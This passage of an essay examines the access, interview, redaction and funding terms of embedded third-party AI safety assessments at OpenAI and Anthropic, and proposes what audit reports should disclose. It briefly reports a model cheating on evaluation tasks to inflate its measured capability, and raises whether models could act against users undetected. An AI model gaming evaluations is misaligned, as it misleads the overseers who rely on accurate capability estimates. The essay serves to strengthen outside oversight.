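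OpenAI controls both who the assessors are and whom they interview. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). That is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets. Its control over interviews is more damaging. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An engineer not on the list therefore couldn't tell them about a deleted log without OpenAI knowing. Under these terms, a lack of reports from employees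 would be very weak evidence that nothing was altered.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. An assessor can't easily judge the reason given without seeing the facts behind it. Technical infeasibility is a particular problem for an auditor, because a developer that has deleted a log can truthfully say it can't supply it. The auditor should ask when supplying the item became infeasible, and report "unable to determine" if it gets no answer.

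Under the rule on attested statements, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ordered the transcripts deleted. Apollo could look for the order in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of a report, and others can later hold the company to a formal statement. But the rule also lets the company under examination block the publication of true testimony about events that left no record.

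OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, which limits what readers can check. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. The evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer did not have this right.

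Transluce has similar rights and some additional ones. It can request more access during its six weeks on site. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it would learn of any problem Transluce found with an internal-only model, although the public would not.

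The pilot also gives OpenAI time to prepare the evaluations under review. Transluce published its plan on 13 November, more than two weeks before its access begins in early December. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has altered the evaluations, but an auditor checking for alterations would still want hashes of them from before the negotiations began.

### The dispute over the terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff tell outsiders what they are missing.

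Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access and aren't "hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access.

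Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Different terms also make the results harder to compare. If Apollo reports a problem and Transluce doesn't, Transluce may not have been able to see it.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the rules as a balance between deep access and security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information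 to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The assessors make fairly modest claims for the agreements. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, that the pilot is a first step towards a broader assessment in early 2027, and that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo described its own pilot as an ambitious first step. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was also saying OpenAI had narrowed the work, and that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

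The critics are right that these terms fall short of the September promise. OpenAI's security concerns justify vetting visitors and keeping its devices on site, but not preventing an approved assessor from choosing which employees to interview. That restriction may do limited damage to Apollo's assessment, because Apollo can answer much of its question about models from training data and transcripts. But an auditor who suspected the company itself would need to be free to choose whom to interview.

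### Anthropic's arrangements and the question of payment

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators more freedom, including the right to publish on incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR has also worked with Anthropic under tighter terms. It was unpaid when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

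Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

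Auditors in other industries are normally paid, and payment need not corrupt an audit. A wider partnership with the developer is a bigger worry, because a harsh finding could cost the auditor far more than the audit fee. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies its devices and workspace. An unpaid evaluator also needs the developer's permission to come back.

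Possible deals matter as well as existing ones. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the approach.

### What the report should disclose

A report needs enough detail for readers to see where its conclusions stop. For the invented June inspection, the disclosures might look like this:

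| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date of notice | The head of policy learned of the inspection at 11:20 on 1 June; working access began on 15 June |
| Delays | The developer had promised access by 12 June and blamed a security update |
| Refusals | Two chat channels, because they contained customer data |
| Items not seen | The disks removed on 6 June |
| Changes during the review | New monitoring rules on 18 June; the findings describe the rules as they stood on 15 June |
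| Fixes not verified | The developer says it closed a network gap on 22 June; the auditor has not tested this |
| Redactions | Two passages, one of which contained evidence for a finding |
| Who paid | The auditor's own funds; the developer supplied laptops and $30,000 of computing |

The entry for unverified fixes stops a journalist who shortens the report from presenting a developer's assurance as the auditor's finding. Every report should use the same headings, even when there is nothing to declare. If a contract forbids the auditor to mention redactions, readers will at least notice the missing entry and ask why.

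Evaluators already publish some of this. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. It also listed what OpenAI had provided, including a version of the model without its usual safeguards. These disclosures help readers judge how independent the evaluation was, though they don't make it more independent.

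OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report state the claim under test, the exact system and settings, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for distorted results. In one example, METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the result depends on whether those successes are counted. The playbook's list covers how evaluators test a system but not the terms on which they got access, so an auditor would need to add the notice date, refusals and funding.

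Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control of the report, state whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions, and list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would put a senior employee in charge of the response and publish a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government body if internal oversight fails.

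The auditor can also timestamp a hash of the unredacted report before sending it to the developer. A board committee, regulator or court that obtains the full text years later can then confirm that nobody has changed it and compare it with the public version.
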